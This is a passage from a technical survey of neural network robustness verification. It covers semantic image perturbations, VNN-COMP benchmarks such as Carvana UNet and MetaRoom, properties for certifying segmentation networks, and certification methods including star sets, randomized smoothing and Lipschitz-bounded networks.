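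Mohapatra and colleagues built such layers for rotation and several colour changes in their Semantify-NN toolkit. In one test on a small classifier of German traffic signs, they changed the image's lightness, measured from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With a separate range for each pixel, they could prove robustness to changes of 0.005 on average. The extra layers raised this to 0.134, and splitting the range of lightness raised it to 0.332. A grid search found failures at 0.365 on average, so better bounds could have added very little. However, each proof rules out only one randomly chosen wrong sign per image, and a proof against all 42 wrong signs would probably cover a smaller range.

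This construction entered VNN-COMP in 2022 with the CIFAR bias-field benchmark. A bias field is a smooth variation in brightness across an image, such as the darkening a lens can cause in the corners. Müller and colleagues describe a fully connected layer that computes the changed image from 16 parameters, with ε = 0.06, followed by a classifier with eight convolutional layers. The verifier therefore searches 16 dimensions instead of the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image. Splitting the input ranges is still much less practical than with one parameter, because halving all 16 once produces 65,536 parts.

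### Blur and rotation

Blur is the easiest of the spatial changes to encode. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use a kernel that moves from no blur to full blur as a strength z goes from 0 to 1. For diagonal camera shake over three pixels, it is

K(z) = (1 − z) · [0 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 0] + z · [0 0 ⅓; 0 ⅓ 0; ⅓ 0 0]

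Convolution is linear in the kernel, so the changed image is x₀ + z(x₀ ∗ P − x₀), where P is the kernel for full blur. As z goes from 0 to 1, the image moves in a straight line from the sharp photograph to the blurred one, and a single linear layer computes it. The midpoint corresponds to a camera that holds still for half the exposure and shakes over the full distance for the rest. A steady shake over half the distance produces a different image, which doesn't lie on the line for long blurs.

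Brückner and Lomuscio tested a network with 11.7 million parameters on 50 CIFAR-10 images. With the three-pixel diagonal blur at any strength up to full, their verifier proved 40 properties and falsified 10. With a nine-pixel blur, it proved 17 and falsified 33. It never timed out. The length and strength of the blur affected the results much more than network size did.

They also tried an older method that gives each pixel a range from the darkest to the lightest value in its neighbourhood. Together these ranges form a box that covers every kernel whose entries are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so a proof would be stronger. But the verifier proved nothing on this network or on three sets of smaller ones. Even for three-pixel kernels, it found counterexamples to all 50 properties of the large network. A counterexample from the box can combine the darkest neighbour at one pixel with the lightest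 at the next, and usually no single kernel produces that combination.

Rotation is harder because each pixel's value is a very nonlinear function of the angle. An original pixel strongly influences a given position over a very small range of angles and has no influence on it at most others. Shifts by whole pixels need no verifier, because there are only 441 ways to shift an image by up to ten pixels in each direction and one can run the network on all of them.

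Linear bounds cause a second difficulty with rotation. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier that uses linear bounds can verify a set of images in one pass, it also verifies all their weighted averages. Suppose the set contains a minus sign at every angle from 0° to 90°. The average of the 0° and 90° images is a faint plus sign. If the network correctly labels this as a plus, a single pass over the whole range must fail, even if the network recognises the minus sign at every angle, so the verifier has to split the range.

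For the traffic-sign classifier, checking the whole range of rotations in one pass proved robustness only up to 0.04° on average. Mohapatra and colleagues then split the range into half-degree intervals and each interval into 100 pieces. They bounded each piece separately, but saved time by computing one set of linear bounds per interval for its pieces to share. Splitting the range this way raised the average to 31.5°, close to the 33.4° at which a grid search found failures.

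### Combined changes

A camera on a rough road produces blur and sensor noise at the same time. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, CVPR 2026) combines both in one layer. Each entry of the blur kernel can vary separately within a range, and each pixel value can then change by up to 0.04, or about 10 on the usual 0–255 scale.

In Duong and colleagues' tests with horizontal motion blur, α,β-CROWN proved 169 of 300 properties and falsified 73 when only the strength of the blur varied. With the combined changes, it proved 50 and falsified 206. They take this as a sign that networks that seemed robust are not. But the proofs for blur strength alone are still correct, and a much larger set of changes was bound to contain more counterexamples.

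Some of the added images are also far darker or lighter than the original, unlike ordinary motion blur. A blur preserves brightness only if its kernel entries sum to 1. In the example for blur angles from 0° to 45°, eleven entries vary independently between 0 and 1/5, so their sum can be anything from 0 to 2.2. The combination also loses the main computational advantage of the extra layers, because with noise on every pixel the verifier again has more inputs than the photograph has values.

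### Camera motion and MetaRoom

When a camera turns without changing its position, the new image follows from the old one by a fixed formula, apart from the parts that were outside the frame. When it moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones, so the new image also depends on how far away everything is. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, avoid this problem by restricting themselves to flat surfaces such as traffic signs and road markings. A camera rotation R and shift t then move each point of the image by the matrix

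H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹

where K contains the focal length and image centre, and n and d describe the direction and distance of the surface. Durand and colleagues bound each pixel above and below by piecewise linear functions of the camera's motion. This preserves the connection between pixels that fixed ranges would lose.

The method was tested on traffic-sign networks from VNN-COMP, with rotations of up to 5° or shifts of up to one metre. It certified no cases on 100 images for any of the six types of motion. Because 178 checks timed out, this does not prove that the networks fail everywhere. For a runway-visibility classifier for pilots, the method certified 16% of the test images for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

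MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark on indoor scenes, covers camera movement in scenes with depth. Each room is represented by a dense cloud of coloured points, from which the view from any camera position can be computed. The networks sort images of 32 × 56 pixels into 20 classes. In the original research problem, one number varies, either the camera's position along one axis or its angle about another. Ladner and colleagues give example radii of 0.00025° for the angle and 0.00001 m for the position, a distance that a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second.

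Even for these tiny motions, the competition version gives the verifier only the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes while the camera moves, as 5,376 separate ranges, and not the motion itself. A proof is valid for the motion if the ranges are correct, which the verifier cannot check. But a counterexample may be an image that the camera could not see at any point in the motion, so a falsified MetaRoom instance is only weak evidence that the network fails when the camera moves.

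The replacement also prevents the verifier from splitting the camera's position into smaller intervals. The proposers would have to do this themselves and compute new ranges for each interval. At a radius of 0.00001 m, it takes 1,000 instances to cover one centimetre of movement in each direction along one axis, and 100,000 to cover a metre. That might be feasible for one axis, but not for all six numbers that describe a camera's position and orientation.

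### Changes from a generative model

Rain and dusk have no simple formula, but a network can be trained to produce them. The distribution-shift benchmark in VNN-COMP uses this approach on handwritten digits. A generative network takes a digit and a short code, and produces a slanted version of the digit for a classifier to label. The combined network has 792 inputs. The 784 pixels of the original digit stay fixed, and only the eight numbers of the code can vary, within a ball around a typical value that another network computes. Slanting has an exact formula, so this benchmark is useful mainly as an example of how to handle changes that have no such formula.

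The cGAN benchmark varies the inputs to an image generator instead of altering a photograph. Its first network, the generator, draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and its second estimates that distance from the image. Each instance confines the generator's five inputs to small ranges and allows the estimate a slightly wider range than the requested distance, with the same centre. The images are 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels.

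This property checks only that two networks agree, so it can hold even when both are wrong about the distance. For example, it would hold if the generator drew a vehicle 20 metres away when asked for 15, and the second network estimated the distance as 15 metres. A proof about generated rain has the same weakness, because someone would still have to show, with statistical tests on real photographs, that the generated images resemble real rain closely enough.

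### The dispute over pixel norms

Durand and colleagues argue that a pixel-norm ball large enough to contain the views from a moving camera also contains so many other images that the bounds become useless. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* makes a similar criticism, that letting every input value change independently does not account for the coordinated changes that filters and other transformations cause. The brightness example supports both criticisms. A brightness change of 0.2 needs a ball with ε = 51/255, while many VNN-COMP benchmarks use 1/255, which covers a change of only about 0.004.

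The best argument for pixel norms is that they are exact. A photograph and a value of ε completely define the set of inputs to check, so two teams that report results for ε = 1/255 have tested the same changes. Camera motion requires further choices, such as the focal length, the method of interpolation and what to put in the parts of the image that the photograph doesn't show. Durand and colleagues certified 33% of their CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 2.5° to one side when they filled these parts with grey, and 42% when they repeated the pixels at the edge. A benchmark on camera motion has to publish all these choices, preferably as layers in the network file.

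Requiring a network to withstand faint noise before testing it on fog is reasonable where an attacker might alter the digital image. It is a weak first test for other hazards, because passing it is little evidence that a network can handle them. On a CIFAR-100 network, Duong and colleagues found no counterexamples when each pixel value could change by 0.01. When the entries of a blur kernel could also change by 0.1, they found counterexamples to 85% of the properties.

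## What robustness means for semantic segmentation

A robustness instance for a classifier nearly always requires the predicted label to stay the same. A segmentation network predicts hundreds of thousands of labels, and some can change harmlessly, for example when the outline of a parked car moves by one pixel. Pal, Lee and Johnson argue in *Benchmark* that the classifier property doesn't carry over to segmentation, because it takes a cluster of pixels to identify an object. Anyone who proposes a segmentation benchmark therefore has to decide which changes count as harmful.

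In the formulas below, Ω is the set of all N pixels, y_p is the reference label of pixel p, and ŷ_p(x) is the label the network gives to p on input x. As before, X is the perturbation set.

### Five properties, from strict to loose

The strictest property requires every pixel to keep its label:

ŷ_p(x) = y_p for all p ∈ Ω and all x ∈ X

In a street photograph, it is rare for every pixel to keep its reference label under all small changes to the image. Where two objects meet, the scores of their classes are nearly equal, and a tiny change can reverse their order. The property can also hold when the network is wrong. If the reference labels are the network's own labels for the original photograph, the pixels of a pedestrian it missed count as robust as long as their labels don't change.

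A pixel-share property requires at least a share q of the pixels to be correct on every input:

min over x ∈ X of |{p ∈ Ω : ŷ_p(x) = y_p}| / N ≥ q

With q = 0.9, a photograph of 1024 × 512 pixels can have 52,428 wrong labels and still meet the threshold. That is enough to mislabel every pixel of a distant pedestrian who covers 500 pixels (0.1% of the image), or of a pedestrian close to the car who covers 100 × 300 pixels. The noise pattern that Metzen and colleagues used to remove pedestrians from the segmentation left the labels of 86% of the other pixels unchanged, so it would meet a threshold of 80% on a photograph with few pedestrian pixels.

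A class-IoU property looks at one class c. Let C be the set of pixels with reference label c, and Ĉ(x) the set of pixels that the network labels c on input x. The property is

min over x ∈ X of |C ∩ Ĉ(x)| / |C ∪ Ĉ(x)| ≥ τ

Correctly labelled road and sky pixels no longer raise the result, because pixels outside both sets don't count. But C contains all the pedestrians in the photograph, so a network can miss a small pedestrian and still score well by labelling a large one correctly. If a photograph shows no pedestrian, the IoU is 0 if the network labels any pixel as pedestrian and 0/0 otherwise, so the benchmark needs a rule for such photographs.

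A lost-pixel limit counts only the pixels of a critical class that the network misses:

max over x ∈ X of |C \ Ĉ(x)| ≤ k

Dividing the count by |C| gives the false negative rate. The limit k has to be well below the size of the smallest pedestrian the network must detect, since a child who covers 80 pixels can be missed entirely when k is 100. The limit doesn't restrict false alarms, so a network that labels the whole image as pedestrian meets it even with k = 0, although a car that relied on this network would brake when no pedestrian was there.

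Finally, a region property protects a chosen set of pixels R, such as the lane ahead, and lists the acceptable labels L:

ŷ_p(x) ∈ L for all p ∈ R and all x ∈ X

If R covers a cyclist, L could contain both "person" and "rider", since the car should brake for either. The property places no requirement on anything outside R, including a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.

If the reference labels are correct, the all-pixels property implies the other four. How strict those four are relative to one another depends on the thresholds and the region. For example, a street photograph might show a near pedestrian who covers 10,000 pixels and a distant one on the pavement who covers 500. The network labels the distant pedestrian as pavement in one altered version of the photograph, and labels 500 pixels of the empty lane ahead as pedestrian in another.

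| Property | Distant pedestrian vanishes | False pedestrian in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel keeps its label | violated | violated |
| At least 90% of pixels correct | satisfied (99.9%) | satisfied (99.9%) |
| Pedestrian IoU at least 0.9 | satisfied (0.952) | satisfied (0.955) |
| At most 100 pedestrian pixels lost | violated | satisfied (0 lost) |
| Lane ahead stays "road" | satisfied | violated |

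Together, the lost-pixel limit and the lane property catch both failures without requiring every pixel's label to stay the same. For driving, this pair seems better than any single threshold on the whole image.

The pixel share and the class IoU can differ widely on real photographs too. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed minimum values of both on Cityscapes, using networks whose design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1, which is enough to change a single colour value by about 25 on the 0–255 scale, at least 82% of the pixels stay correct on average. For the class "person", the guaranteed IoU is only 3.8%, compared with 47.4% on the unaltered photographs. The true minimum may be much higher, because the calculation allows any change in the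 output up to a certain total size, including changes that no input in the ball produces.

A VNN-COMP instance fixes both the radius and the threshold, and the answer is yes or no. Massena and colleagues instead seek either the worst performance at a given radius or the smallest radius at which performance falls below a given threshold. Both numbers are harder to compute exactly than a yes-or-no answer, but a bound on either is more informative than a result of "unknown".

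### Correct or only stable

The reference labels y_p can come from a human annotator, in which case the property tests correctness, or from the network itself, in which case it tests stability. A new photograph taken on the road has no human labels, so only stability can be checked for it. A stability bound also gives an error bound. If the network mislabels e pixels of the original photograph and changes at most d labels on any image in X, then it mislabels at most e + d pixels on any such image.

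*Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) extended robustness verification from classifiers to segmentation, using measures that Pal and colleagues reuse. The *robustness value* is the share of pixels that keep their correct label on every input in X. The *robustness sensitivity* is the number of other pixels, including undecided ones, divided by the number of attacked input pixels. Pal and colleagues add a *robust IoU*, which averages the IoU over the classes.

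They illustrate these measures with a 4 × 4 pixel image, with three pixels in the digit 1 and 13 in the background. An attack darkens two pixels by one step each, which changes the labels of two background pixels to 7. The robustness value is 14/16 = 0.875, the sensitivity is 2/2 = 1, and the robust IoU is 0.6154.

The mean IoU depends on which classes are averaged. The IoU is 1 for the digit 1 and 11/13 for the background. For the digit 7 it is 0, because no pixel belongs to that class in the reference. The mean of all three is 0.6154, but the mean of the two classes that appear in the reference is 0.923. Pal and colleagues require at least 0.8 in their example, so the same output fails if the digit 7 is included and passes if it is left out.

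Their example property file has a more serious problem. It lists the correct label for each pixel, but a VNN-LIB file has to describe a counterexample. Under that format, the unaltered image counts as a counterexample because all 16 of its pixels are labelled correctly. A correct file would state that at least one pixel has a wrong label. For a street photograph of 1024 × 512 pixels and 19 classes, this requires listing 9,437,184 alternatives, 18 for each pixel.

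Papers also define the status of a pixel differently. Pal and colleagues call a pixel unknown if the verifier can't determine its status. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* calls a pixel non-robust only if its label changes on every image in X, and unknown if it changes on some images but not on others. If X contains the original photograph, no pixel can be non-robust under this definition, because its label is unchanged on that photograph. A pixel with a known counterexample then counts as unknown, along with pixels that the method could not decide. Two papers' counts of unknown pixels may therefore measure different things.

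### Joint and separate bounds

A verifier can check each pixel separately or all pixels together. Separate checks are just as precise for the all-pixels property, which holds exactly when every pixel's smallest margin is positive, and for a region property with a single acceptable label. They can be less precise for properties that count pixels.

Take two pixels whose margins depend on a single input x between −1 and 1:

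- m₁ = 0.1 + x
- m₂ = 0.1 − x

A pixel is correct when its margin is positive. Pixel 1 is wrong when x ≤ −0.1, and pixel 2 is wrong when x ≥ 0.1. The two margins always add up to 0.2, so at least one pixel is correct for every input. A verifier that bounds the margins separately finds a minimum of −0.9 for each, so it cannot count either pixel as robust. It therefore guarantees 0 correct pixels, although the true minimum is 1.

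Writing [m > 0] for 1 if the margin is positive and 0 otherwise, the general rule is

Σ_p min over x of [m_p(x) > 0] ≤ min over x of Σ_p [m_p(x) > 0]

The left side is the number of robust pixels, which the robustness value reports as a share. The right side is the number of correct pixels on the worst single image, for which the pixel-share property sets a minimum. In the example, the robustness value is 0%, but the network always gets at least 50% of the pixels correct. Counting robust pixels is therefore a sound way to prove a pixel-share property, but it can fail to prove one that is true.

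One of two ways to recover the lost pixel is to split the range of x at 0. When x ≥ 0, m₁ is at least 0.1, and when x ≤ 0, m₂ is at least 0.1, so at least one pixel is correct in each half. Splitting takes little computation with one input but a lot with thousands.

The other is to apply linear bounds to the count itself. Neither margin exceeds 1.1, so [m > 0] is always at least m/1.1. Adding the two bounds gives

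count ≥ (m₁ + m₂)/1.1 = 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.18

The x cancels, as the brightness did in the previous section's edge detector. Since the count is a whole number, it must be at least 1.

A verifier can also lose precision within one pixel if it compares separate ranges for the class scores instead of bounding their difference. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* identifies box-shaped output sets, which have a separate range for every score, as a significant source of loose results. Its method computes a more flexible set but then reduces it to separate score ranges to decide each pixel, which loses some of the added precision.

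### A lower bound on class IoU

A verifier can bound class IoU from separate results for each pixel, even though IoU is a ratio of two counts that both change with the input. Let A be the pixels in C that the verifier has proved receive the label c on every input. Let U be the pixels outside C for which it has not ruled out the label c.

On any input x, the network labels at least the pixels in A correctly, so |C ∩ Ĉ(x)| ≥ |A|. The union C ∪ Ĉ(x) consists of C and any outside pixels that the network labels c. All of those outside pixels belong to U, so the union has at most |C| + |U| pixels. Therefore

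IoU ≥ |A| / (|C| + |U|) for every x ∈ X

Suppose a pedestrian is 10 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, so |C| = 200, and the changes in X can shift the network's outline of the pedestrian by one column to the left or right. The eight inner columns always keep their label, which gives |A| = 160. The one column just outside each side can also gain the label, which gives |U| = 40. The bound is 160/240 = 0.67.

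On any single image, however, the outline shifts only one way. The network misses 20 pedestrian pixels and wrongly labels 20 others as pedestrian, so the true minimum is 180/220 = 0.82. A property with a threshold of 0.75 would be true but could not be proved with this bound. Outlines that move as a whole are common in segmentation, so the gap between joint and separate bounds will often matter.

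A pixel outside C can change label as long as it never takes the label c, which is guaranteed if one other class always scores higher than c. For example, a pixel that changes between road and pavement does not affect the IoU for pedestrians. If the verifier checked only whether labels stay the same, 60 such changes would lower the bound to 160/300 = 0.53.

Massena and colleagues improve on fully separate counting by using the limit on the total change in the output. Removing correct pedestrian pixels and adding false ones both count toward this limit, so an attacker cannot do both to the maximum. Their program tries the possible ways to divide the allowed change between the two and keeps the lowest IoU.

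### Carvana UNet

Carvana UNet, the segmentation benchmark from the 2022 competition, uses a pixel-share property. Yonggang Luo and Jinyan Ma of Changan proposed it, hoping to encourage tool developers to support segmentation networks, according to the description reproduced by Müller and colleagues. A year later, *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild* (Luo, Ma and Han, 2023) still reported hardly any verification benchmarks related to driving.

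The images come from 5,088 photographs of 318 cars, each shown from 16 angles. The task is to separate the car from the background, and the images contain no traffic scenes. Luo and Ma reduced the photographs to 31 × 47 (1,457) pixels and trained two simplified versions of U-Net, a common segmentation design. The smaller network has four convolutional layers, each followed by a normalisation layer and ReLUs. The larger one adds a layer that averages neighbouring pixels and another that restores the resolution. The networks have between 275,000 and 373,000 units, which was large for the competition in 2022.

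The networks count the correct pixels themselves, so they take a reference mask as a fourth input channel, besides the three for colour. The mask marks each pixel as car or background, and the single output is the number of pixels on which the network's prediction matches it. Only the 4,371 colour values vary, each by up to 1/255 or 3/255. The property requires more than 1,314 matching pixels, or about 90%, so a counterexample has at least 143 mismatches.

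The reference mask is the network's own prediction, so the property tests stability, not correctness. A network that labelled every pixel as background would satisfy it on every instance. Luo and Ma reduced this problem by selecting photographs on which the smaller network labelled 98.8% of the pixels correctly and the larger one 99%. These figures must refer to the annotated masks, since a network's prediction always matches itself. For the smaller network, at most 17 pixels are wrong initially and at most 142 can change, so a proof guarantees that at least 1,298 pixels, or 89%, are correct.

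The results list 72 instances of 300 seconds each, which exactly fill the six-hour cap. Three of the eleven verifiers proved any of them.

| Verifier | Verified | Falsified | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 0 | 33 |
| MN-BaB (ETH Zurich) | 19 | 0 | 53 |
| VeriNet (Imperial College London) | 3 | 0 | 69 |

α,β-CROWN was the fastest on all 39 instances that it proved, and these included every instance that the other two proved. On one that all three settled, α,β-CROWN took 2.3 seconds, MN-BaB 28 and VeriNet 264. The organisers ran the benchmark again in 2023 without counting it towards the ranking. Brix and colleagues list only α,β-CROWN, again with 39 proofs and no counterexamples.

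Nobody has settled the remaining 33 instances in either edition. They may be true properties that are too hard to prove in five minutes, or false ones whose counterexamples the attacks missed. The benchmark is also a poor test of soundness because no instance has a known counterexample. The organisers penalise a false proof only when another tool produces a counterexample, so a program that reported "verified" for all 72 instances without examining them would have received full marks.

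The pixel share is a reasonable measure when one car fills much of the picture, but in a street scene of the same size, 142 pixels would be enough to hide several distant pedestrians. The benchmark could check a better property with little change. If its added layers counted only the pixels that the mask marks as pedestrian, a lower limit on the output would limit how many of those pixels could be lost, and the property file would still need only one condition on one output.

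## Proofs and statistical certificates for segmentation networks

Verifiers proved Carvana UNet properties on images of 31 × 47 pixels. Researchers have tried four ways to go beyond that size. Star sets and Lipschitz bounds give proofs, while randomized smoothing and conformal inference give statistical certificates. Smoothing and conformal certificates can both be stated at 99.9%, but only the smoothing figure applies to a limit on what an attacker can do.

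### Star sets

A star set describes many images at once. It consists of a centre c, some directions v₁ to vₘ, and linear limits on how far one may move along each direction:

{c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Pα ≤ q}

Suppose an attacker may darken each of two pixels by up to one grey level. Then c is the photograph, v₁ is −1 at the first pixel and 0 elsewhere, v₂ does the same for the second pixel, and α₁ and α₂ lie between 0 and 1. Convolution, average pooling and transposed convolution (a layer that enlarges an image) are all linear, so the verifier can compute the exact set of outputs by applying them to the centre c and the directions v₁ and v₂.

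In the small network from the first section, the star for (z₁, z₂) has centre (0, 0) and directions (2, −1) and (0, 1). Unlike interval arithmetic, it captures that both values depend on x₁.

An unstable ReLU bends the set, so one star no longer describes it exactly. The exact method splits the star in two at each such unit. The approximate method adds a new variable for the unit's output and confines it to the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the upper line that linear bounds also use. On the small network, it gives y ≥ 0.5, the same result as linear bounds. To draw the triangle, the verifier needs a lower and an upper limit for each unit's input. Finding the tightest limits takes two linear programs per unit, which is slow in a network with many ReLUs.

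In *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, Tran and colleagues let the user choose what percentage of these programs to solve. They built the method into NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, and tested it on M2NIST, a set of 64 × 84 pixel images with up to three handwritten digits each. The networks that were accurate, robust and easy to verify used transposed convolution to enlarge feature maps, average pooling to shrink them, and few ReLU layers.

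Pal and colleagues later ran the approximate method on 100 digit images of 28 × 28 pixels, where between one and five pixels could darken by one grey level. On average, it proved more than 783.8 of each image's 784 pixels robust. But such a small attack probably leaves almost every ReLU stable, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on harder cases.

Memory is the main obstacle on larger images. VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial for NNV, gives the example of a 128 × 128 image with 11 classes, which has 180,224 output scores. If all 49,152 colour values can vary, the star set has at least that many directions, each storing one number per output score. At four bytes per number, they take up 35 GB, more than the 24 GB graphics card that most VNN-COMP teams chose. For a 1024 × 2048 street photograph with 19 classes, the same calculation gives about a million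 GB. StarV, a related tool, reduces memory use by storing star sets in a sparse form, according to its abstract.

The latest version of NNV doesn't remove this obstacle. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) extends star sets to video, graph networks and small errors in a network's weights, such as those from rounding. On a classifier for four-frame videos of digits, NNV3 proved 7 of 10 cases at each of three radii. Support for segmentation dates from the previous version, and the new evaluation includes no segmentation network. For large segmentation networks, Tumlin and colleagues recommend a conformal method instead, because "high-dimensional semantic segmentation defeats exact verification".

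### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and chooses each pixel's label by a vote over the outputs. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the original network, so a car that relied on it would have to repeat the whole procedure for every frame.

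A small change δ to the photograph shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If a label wins with probability p around the original photograph, its probability around the changed one is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, the certified radius is 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.17.

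Researchers first used this method for classifiers, and it does not carry over directly to labeling two million pixels. Treating the whole label map as a single class fails because no map would win a majority. Even if each pixel kept its label with probability 0.999999, independently of the others, all 2,097,152 pixels of a 1024 × 2048 image would keep their labels only 12% of the time. Certifying each pixel separately and reporting the smallest radius also fails, because one unstable pixel on an outline reduces that radius to zero.

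Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, solved this by letting the procedure abstain on individual pixels. Their algorithm, SegCertify, works as follows:

1. Run the network on 10 noisy copies and take each pixel's most common label as a guess.
2. Run it on 100 fresh copies and count the votes for each guess.
3. For each pixel, compute how likely a count this high would be if the label's true probability were no more than a threshold τ, such as 0.75. This is the pixel's p-value.
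4. Certify the pixels whose p-values are small enough, and abstain on the rest.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because reusing the first ones would bias the test toward a label that did well in the first vote by chance.

The error limit for each pixel has to account for the number of pixels tested. At an error rate of 0.001 per pixel, up to 2,097 of the 2,097,152 pixels could receive a false certificate. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of pixels, which gives a limit of 0.001/2,097,152 = 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each. If a label's true probability is 0.75, the probability that all n copies vote for it is 0.75ⁿ, which first falls below the limit at n = 75. A pixel therefore needs at least 75 unanimous votes to be certified. With 100 copies, it can still be certified if up to two vote for another label.

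SegCertify normally uses Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values and relaxes the limit slightly after each pixel that passes. On street scenes, this correction raised certified accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points at most with a single image scale, and by 1.25 points when the network combined several scales. Both corrections keep the probability of any false certificate in the image below 0.001.

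Allowing a few false certificates further reduces the number of votes needed. If up to 99 are acceptable, the limit for each pixel is 100 times higher, and 59 unanimous votes are enough. However, 99 pixels can cover an entire distant pedestrian.

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 Cityscapes photographs with HRNetV2, a large segmentation network that they had trained on noisy images. A scale of 0.25 means they shrank each side of the image to a quarter of its length before running the network, then enlarged the result.

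| Scale | Noise σ | Copies | Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Abstained | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% | 93 s |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% | 92 s |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.17 | 84% | 7% | 70 s |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 500 | 0.82 | 77% | 20% | 230 s |
| Six scales combined | 0.25 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 9% | 1,041 s |

The smaller scale performs better at σ = 0.50 because shrinking the image averages out some of the noise. An ordinary network without a certificate labels 97% of the pixels correctly. Mean IoU drops more than pixel accuracy, from 0.81 to 0.59 at full scale. Abstentions are most common where classes meet, so small objects are probably affected most, since much of their area lies near a boundary.

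These certificates, from 2021, were the first for full-size street photographs, but their radius is tiny for changes that affect the whole image. The photograph has 6,291,456 colour values. An ℓ2 radius of 0.17 allows a change of about 0.02 of a grey level in every value, or 43 grey levels in a single value. Covering a change of one grey level in every value, as in the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 1/255, would require a radius of 9.8. With τ = 0.75, that requires noise with σ = 14.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

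Fischer and colleagues state that a certified pixel's output stays the same throughout the ball, but their proof shows only that the majority label stays the same, so the procedure can still abstain on a perturbed image. Suppose the network labels a pixel "person" whenever one input value exceeds a limit, and in the photograph this value is 0.17 above the limit. With σ = 0.25, the network labels the pixel "person" in 75.2% of noisy copies, just above the certification threshold. If an attacker lowers the value by 0.1, the share drops to 61%, which is still a majority, but the procedure now abstains. An attacker who can't change a pedestrian's label to "road" may therefore still be able to leave a gap in the label map where the pedestrian is, and the car needs a safe rule for gaps.

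Later methods aim to reduce abstentions or enlarge the radius. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a coarser class where a fine one is too unstable. If the network labels a pixel "car" in 60 noisy copies, "truck" in 38 and "road" in two, neither "car" nor "truck" passes, but "vehicle" does, with 98 copies. The coarser label is usually good enough for braking. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) combines smoothing with diffusion models, which can remove noise from each copy before the network labels it.

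Another successor, LocalizedLP, relies on the fact that a pixel's label depends mostly on nearby parts of the image, so an attacker has to divide a limited change between distant targets. Massena and colleagues report that it needs 153,600 noisy copies and 1,204 seconds per image on Cityscapes.

### Masked copies against patches

A sticker or a patch of dirt can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so a guarantee for a small ℓ2 ball does not apply. Voting across copies of the image still works if each copy hides part of the image instead of adding noise. Defences of this type began with classifiers, and the same argument applies to each pixel of a label map.

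To defend against patches up to 32 pixels wide, a 2048-column photograph can be divided into 64 vertical strips of 32 columns each and copied five times. The first copy shows strips 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows strips 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each copy fills its hidden strips with grey or with the output of an inpainting network. The segmentation network labels every pixel in each copy, and the majority label is used. A patch touches at most two neighbouring strips, which appear in different copies, so it can affect at most two of the five votes. If all five copies of the clean photograph give a pixel the same label, at least three still do after the attack, and the majority label cannot change.

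This proof is deterministic. It covers any patch content and, for a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, all 2,002,881 positions, yet it takes only five runs of the network. Accuracy is hard to maintain because each copy hides four fifths of the scene. A distant pedestrian ten pixels wide can disappear from four copies, and the five votes will then rarely agree.

A weaker goal is to detect the attack. The defence needs a set of masks that completely hides every possible patch in at least one copy of the image, and each copy can show most of the scene. The defence raises an alarm wherever the label from a masked copy differs from the label from the full image. If every masked copy of the clean photograph gives the label "person", the copy that hides the patch still gives "person" under attack, so the full image must either give the same label or trigger the alarm. A car would also need a procedure for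 responding to alarms, and an attacker could cause false alarms on purpose.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a network limits how fast its output can change:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂

Computing L exactly for an ordinary network is NP-hard, and multiplying its layers' constants usually gives a bound too large to be useful. Massena and colleagues instead build a network from layers that each have a constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1. Their design follows DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network. It has none of the attention layers that many newer networks use, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

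A certificate then needs only one run of the network. Let m be the gap between the two highest class scores of a correctly labelled pixel. The smallest output change that closes this gap lowers the higher score by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, so it has length m/√2. Therefore, no input change smaller than r = m/(√2·L) can change the pixel's label.

The attacker has one perturbation budget for all the pixels, so a set of pixels can change together only if their r² values add up to no more than ε². Adding the r² values from the smallest up, and stopping before the total exceeds ε², gives the largest number of pixels that could change. For example, if 1,000 pixels each have r = 0.01 and the attack has ε = 0.1, all of them could change when checked separately, but at most 100 could change together, because 100 × 0.01² = 0.1².

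Massena and colleagues compared this method with SegCertify on an ordinary network of similar design, using Cityscapes images reduced to 1024 × 1024 pixels. They counted abstentions as errors and chose the best noise level for each run.

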